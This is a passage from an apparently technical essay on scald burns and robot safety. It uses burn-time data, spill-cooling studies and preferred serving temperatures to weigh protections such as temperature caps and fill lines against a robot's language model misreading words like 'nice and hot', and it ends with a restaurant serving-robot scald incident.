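Here $c(0)$ is the concentration of living cells before the burn and $c(t)$ the concentration after $t$ seconds. $T$ is the temperature of the tissue in kelvins, $R$ is the gas constant, and $A$ and $E_a$ are constants fitted to experiments. The integral adds up the damage over time, and the rate of damage rises exponentially with temperature. When $\Omega$ reaches 1, about 37% of the cells are still alive. *Comprehensive method to predict and quantify scald burns from beverage spills* (Abraham et al., 2016) counts tissue beyond that point as fully injured.

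With their constants ($A = 3.1 \times 10^{98}$ per second and $E_a = 6.28 \times 10^8$ joules per kilomole), tissue held at 50 °C reaches $\Omega = 1$ after 17 minutes, at 55 °C after 30 seconds and at 60 °C after 1 second. Each extra degree roughly doubles the rate of damage.

Skin takes time to heat through under hot water, so a deep burn at 60 °C takes longer than a second. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's leaflet *Avoiding Tap Water Scalds* gives official figures for adults. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* cites figures from Moritz and Henriques.

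| Water temperature | Time to a burn, CPSC | Time to a burn, Moritz and Henriques |
|---|---|---|
| 66 °C (150 °F) | 2 s, third-degree | no figure cited |
| 60 °C (140 °F) | 6 s | 3 s second-degree, 5 s third-degree |
| 54 to 55 °C (130 °F) | 30 s | 20 to 30 s, deep second-degree |
| 49 °C (120 °F) | 5 min, possibly third-degree | 9 min, second-degree |

The two columns agree well except at 49 °C, where the official leaflet has the deeper burn in the shorter time. The formula is even further off at that temperature. With the constants above it gives 36 minutes, and the time heat needs to reach the deeper skin could only lengthen that. Another pair of constants in the list that Bourdon and colleagues compiled gives 2 minutes. The measured times may also be too short for some skin. *Development of a Consistent and Reproducible Porcine Scald Burn Model* reports that 5 seconds at 80 to 90 °C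 caused only moderate burns in pigs. A designer should go by the shortest measured time and treat it as a rough guide.

Even rough burn times show when stopping can help. If a robot pours water over someone's hand and stops 2 seconds after they call out, water at 55 °C probably leaves the skin red and sore. At 60 °C the person is close to a second-degree burn, and at 66 °C a deep burn may be complete before the robot stops. Most adults would pull their hand away sooner, but according to the CPSC leaflet, most injuries and deaths from hot tap water involve elderly people and children under five. They may be slower to get away, and they would often share a home with a robot helper.

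### A spill cools and a stream doesn't

These times apply to skin that stays in contact with water at a constant temperature. Spilled tea starts to cool as soon as it lands. Abraham and colleagues poured 237, 355 and 473 ml of hot water through one layer of cotton onto glass, which takes up heat much as skin does. They repeated the test at 50 °C on the lead author's forearm and got almost the same result. They then entered the recorded temperatures into a model of the skin that simulated 30 seconds of contact followed by cooling in air.

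In adults, spilled water hotter than about 82 °C burned to the middle of the dermis, 1 millimeter deep. Children's skin is about 70% as thick, and the cooling tables in Bourdon and colleagues' review imply a threshold of about 76 °C for them. Shallower burns can still blister and hurt badly, so neither figure is a safe limit. The review's lead author has served as an expert witness in lawsuits over scalds.

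The volume barely affected the temperature under the spill. The cotton soaked up what it could, and the rest ran off and wet more skin. So a robot that misreads "a bit" and spills twice as much tea causes a larger burn of about the same depth. A splash of a few milliliters probably cools faster than the smallest cupful in the experiment, and its burn may be shallower.

If the spill spreads into a film 1 millimeter thick, each milliliter wets 10 square centimeters, so 50 ml covers at most 500 square centimeters. Doctors count a patient's palm and fingers as 1% of their skin, or about 180 square centimeters for an adult with 1.8 square meters. The spill could scald nearly 3% of that adult's skin, and 10% of the skin of a toddler who has half a square meter.

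Volume does affect depth in one indirect way, because a large drink stays hot longer. Bourdon and colleagues tabulate how drinks cool and how long to wait before a spill would no longer burn to the middle of the dermis. These are the figures for a drink served at 90 °C:

| Cup | After 5 min | After 10 min | Wait for an adult | Wait for a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 237 ml, open | 73 °C | 63 °C | 2 min | 4 min |
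| 237 ml, with lid | 80 °C | 72 °C | 5 min | 9 min |
| 473 ml, open | 78 °C | 70 °C | 4 min | 6 min |
| 473 ml, with lid | 83 °C | 78 °C | 7 min | 12 min |

The cup's material and an insulating sleeve hardly mattered.

*How would you like your tea, vicar?* (Jamnadas-Khoda, See and colleagues, 2010) is less reassuring. The researchers made drinks in 230 ml ceramic mugs with water straight from the kettle. Drinks with milk started at 75 to 77 °C. Black tea and coffee were still above 65 °C after 10 minutes, and the researchers concluded that a full-thickness burn was possible even then. That fits the tap-water times, in which 66 °C takes 2 seconds, but not the spill model. The findings probably differ because tea that runs off an arm behaves like the spill in the model, while tea that pools in a lap or soaks a thick sleeve stays hot for longer. A robot that keeps pouring over a hand replaces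 the cooling water with hot water, so the tap-water times are a better guide for that case.

Sellers commonly serve hot drinks at 71 to 85 °C, as Brown and Diller (2008) report in *Calculating the optimum temperature for serving hot beverages*. A group of 300 people preferred their coffee cooler, at 60 °C on average (standard deviation 8.3 °C). Brown and Diller combined these preferences with a burn model in a single score and found that 57.8 °C was the best compromise between preference and burn risk.

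Robot designers rarely have measurements of how much the meaning of a degree term varies, but these figures come close for "hot". If the preferences follow a bell curve, the quantile rule gives 54 °C when a degree too hot counts three times as much as a degree too cold, and 49 °C when it counts nine times as much. The compromise of 57.8 °C corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.5. Someone who asks for "nice and hot" presumably likes their tea hotter than average, so a default of 49 °C would be too cool for most of them.

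### "Fill it up, nice and hot"

Suppose someone holds out a mug that takes 250 ml to the brim and says "fill it up, nice and hot". They want 200 ml at about 60 °C. The language model turns "nice and hot" into 95 °C and "fill it up" into 300 ml, perhaps because it assumes a larger mug. Each row of the table adds one protection and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Protection | In the mug | Over the brim | Temperature |
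|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 ml | 50 ml, on the hand | 95 °C |
| First portion of 53 ml | 53 ml | none | 95 °C |
| Fill line at 200 ml | 200 ml | none | 95 °C |
| Temperature cap of 60 °C | 250 ml | 50 ml, on the hand | 60 °C |
| Kettle that holds 200 ml | 200 ml | none | 95 °C |
| No pouring into a held cup | 250 ml | 50 ml, on the table | 95 °C |

The small first portion lets the person notice that the tea is far too hot before there is much of it. But they asked for a full mug, so they will say "more", and the rest comes from the same kettle. If the robot then goes back to its reading of 300 ml, the mug still overflows.

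A fill line stops the pour at a measured level, whatever volume the model chose. With the sensor stop from the pouring examples, the robot would start to tilt the jug back at about 187 ml. This requires a sensor that can find the surface of the liquid. The fill line should be lower if the robot is going to carry the mug.

The small kettle limits each pour without a sensor or software. Even if the robot empties it, the 200 ml fits in an empty 250 ml mug, so neither a misread word nor a failed stop can cause an overflow. If the mug already holds 100 ml of tea, though, emptying the kettle spills 50 ml. A dropped kettle also spills at most 200 ml, compared with about 1.7 liters for a full household kettle. The kettle's size is a hard limit only if the robot cannot refill it and pour again until someone has moved the mug.

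The rule against pouring into a held cup keeps the person's hand out of the stream, however the model interprets either word. The robot waits until the mug is on the table, and stops if a hand comes near. A sensor stop takes about 0.2 seconds, during which a hand moving at 1 meter per second covers 20 centimeters, and the jug still drips after that. The clear space around the mug should therefore be wider than 20 centimeters. Tea that overflows the mug can also run off the table's edge into a person's lap.

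Only the temperature cap makes the burn shallower. It doesn't prevent the overflow, but it also covers accidents where the robot read both words correctly, such as a mug slipping from the gripper. Jamnadas-Khoda and colleagues report that three children under five are scalded every day in the United Kingdom after pulling a hot drink onto themselves. A fill line doesn't prevent that, though a robot can at least put the mug down well away from the edge of the table.

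If the robot misreads both words, the fill line, the small kettle and the rule against held cups still limit where the water goes, and the cap still limits how hot it is. A robot needs the cap and at least one of the others. The first portion mainly gives the person a chance to correct the robot, and it works as a limit only until they ask for more.

Tea needs near-boiling water to brew, but the robot can brew it in a closed pot and cool it to the cap before bringing it near anyone. An open 237 ml cup takes 15 minutes to fall from 95 to 58 °C, so adding cold water is quicker. Mixing 100 ml of strong tea at 95 °C with 100 ml of water at 20 °C in the same pot gives 200 ml at 57.5 °C.

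Another objection to a 60 °C cap is that half of coffee drinkers like their coffee hotter. A cap of 68 °C would satisfy about 84% of drinkers, if preferences follow a bell curve, but it would cut the time to a deep burn from around 5 seconds to less than 2. It may be a fair choice for someone who lives alone and has steady hands, but not for a house with a toddler.

The cap also has to act on the right quantity. Limiting the temperature the model may request,

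$$T = \min(T_{\text{word}},\ T_{\max})$$

is another command clamp. It fails if the kettle overheats, or if someone boiled it a minute before the robot picked it up. A thermostatic mixing valve, which blends cold water into hot at the outlet, limits the water that actually comes out.

Household plumbing offers weak evidence that such a limit works better when it is enforced than when owners can change it. In 1988, US manufacturers of water heaters voluntarily adopted a factory setting of 120 °F (49 °C), which owners can turn up. Tap water still causes about one in four scald burns in the country, according to research reported by Medical Xpress (2023), which concluded that the cost of treatment alone justifies seriously considering mandatory mixing valves on new heaters. The Australian state of New South Wales made a maximum of 50 °C compulsory for newly installed bathroom fixtures, and a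 study there found fewer tap-water scalds afterwards. The evidence is weak because the two places differ in many other ways.

Even an enforced limit needs checking at the outlet. The hospital in the study of hot water outlets aims for at most 45 °C, with a cut-off at 50 °C as a backup. Its staff still reported that some taps ran hotter than they should, which was one reason for the study.

### Rules against hot objects

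A maker can avoid the problem by keeping its robot away from hot things. The California company 1X reportedly does this with NEO, its humanoid home robot. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, but the article quotes no technical detail.

NEO appears to be able to handle hot objects but not allowed to. A year earlier, a version called NEO Beta seasoned, flipped and served a steak in a video while a person steered it with a virtual-reality headset. In *Neo Cooking with Nick*, Sleeper (2024) wrote for 1X that cooking would not be available to the first users because the company wanted NEO to gain experience with safer tasks before it handled sharp or hot objects. The company can lift that restriction with an update. The safety features on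 1X's *NEO* product page include a soft body, joints that can't pinch and a low head-injury score, but no temperature limit.

1X may well enforce the rule in software without advertising it, but enforcing it reliably would be hard. With a temperature sensor in its hand, the robot could refuse to pick up anything above 45 °C, but the handle of a full kettle and the outside of an insulated mug are cool. A camera system that recognizes kettles and pans would catch the kettle but might miss soup in a plastic tub. If the rule exists only as an instruction to the robot's language model, it is a soft limit with the same weaknesses as any other.

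If a robot is banned from touching the kettle, an owner with a tremor has to keep pouring their own tea, which may be more dangerous than letting the robot do it.

Other makers accept hot loads and rely on warnings. Bear Robotics' *Safety Precautions*, from the manual for a restaurant serving robot, tells staff to take care when putting hot dishes on the tray and warns people not to get in the robot's path. LG (2023) advertises its serving robot for soup and noodles and gives it six wheels with independent suspension so that less broth spills on uneven floors. Warnings also cover the robot's own heat. Rainbow Robotics' *Fire and Heat Precautions* tells users not to touch the robot during operation and to let it cool for about an hour after long use.

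The standards don't fill this gap. ISO 10218-2:2025 cites ISO 13732, which gives burn thresholds for skin that touches a hot solid surface, such as a motor housing or the side of a mug, but not for tea running over a hand. Home robots are outside the scope of ISO 10218-2 anyway.

### A scald in a restaurant

At least one person has been scalded by food a robot was carrying. On November 14, 2026, a child collided with a serving robot in a South Korean restaurant, and The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports second-degree burns. According to 김 (2026), in the Korean news report *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어*, the robot was carrying hot dishes, including galbitang (beef rib soup), along a corridor where the child was standing. The child looked back, turned to walk on and ran into the robot, and the soup fell on the child's arm. The hospital expects a year of outpatient treatment.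 The parent was negotiating with the restaurant's insurer and pursuing a criminal complaint.

No scald caused by a robot misreading a word of degree seems to have been reported. The closest case is a dancing robot at a hot pot restaurant, which spilled only sauces. Nobody had told it to go "quickly" or to fill a bowl "right up", so the case isn't evidence about misread words.

The case does show that hot liquid can injure someone when the robot is doing its ordinary job. A cap of 60 °C would have made the burn less severe, but few customers would accept galbitang served that cool. The parent blamed the lack of protection and suggested carrying the food lower or under a cover. A low shelf might put the bowls within a toddler's reach, so a cover seems better if it stays on in a collision. Abraham and colleagues set the same condition for lids on cups, because a lid keeps the drink hotter and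 so makes a spill worse if it comes off. A small drink served at 95 °C is still at 75 °C after 10 minutes with a lid, compared with 66 °C without one.
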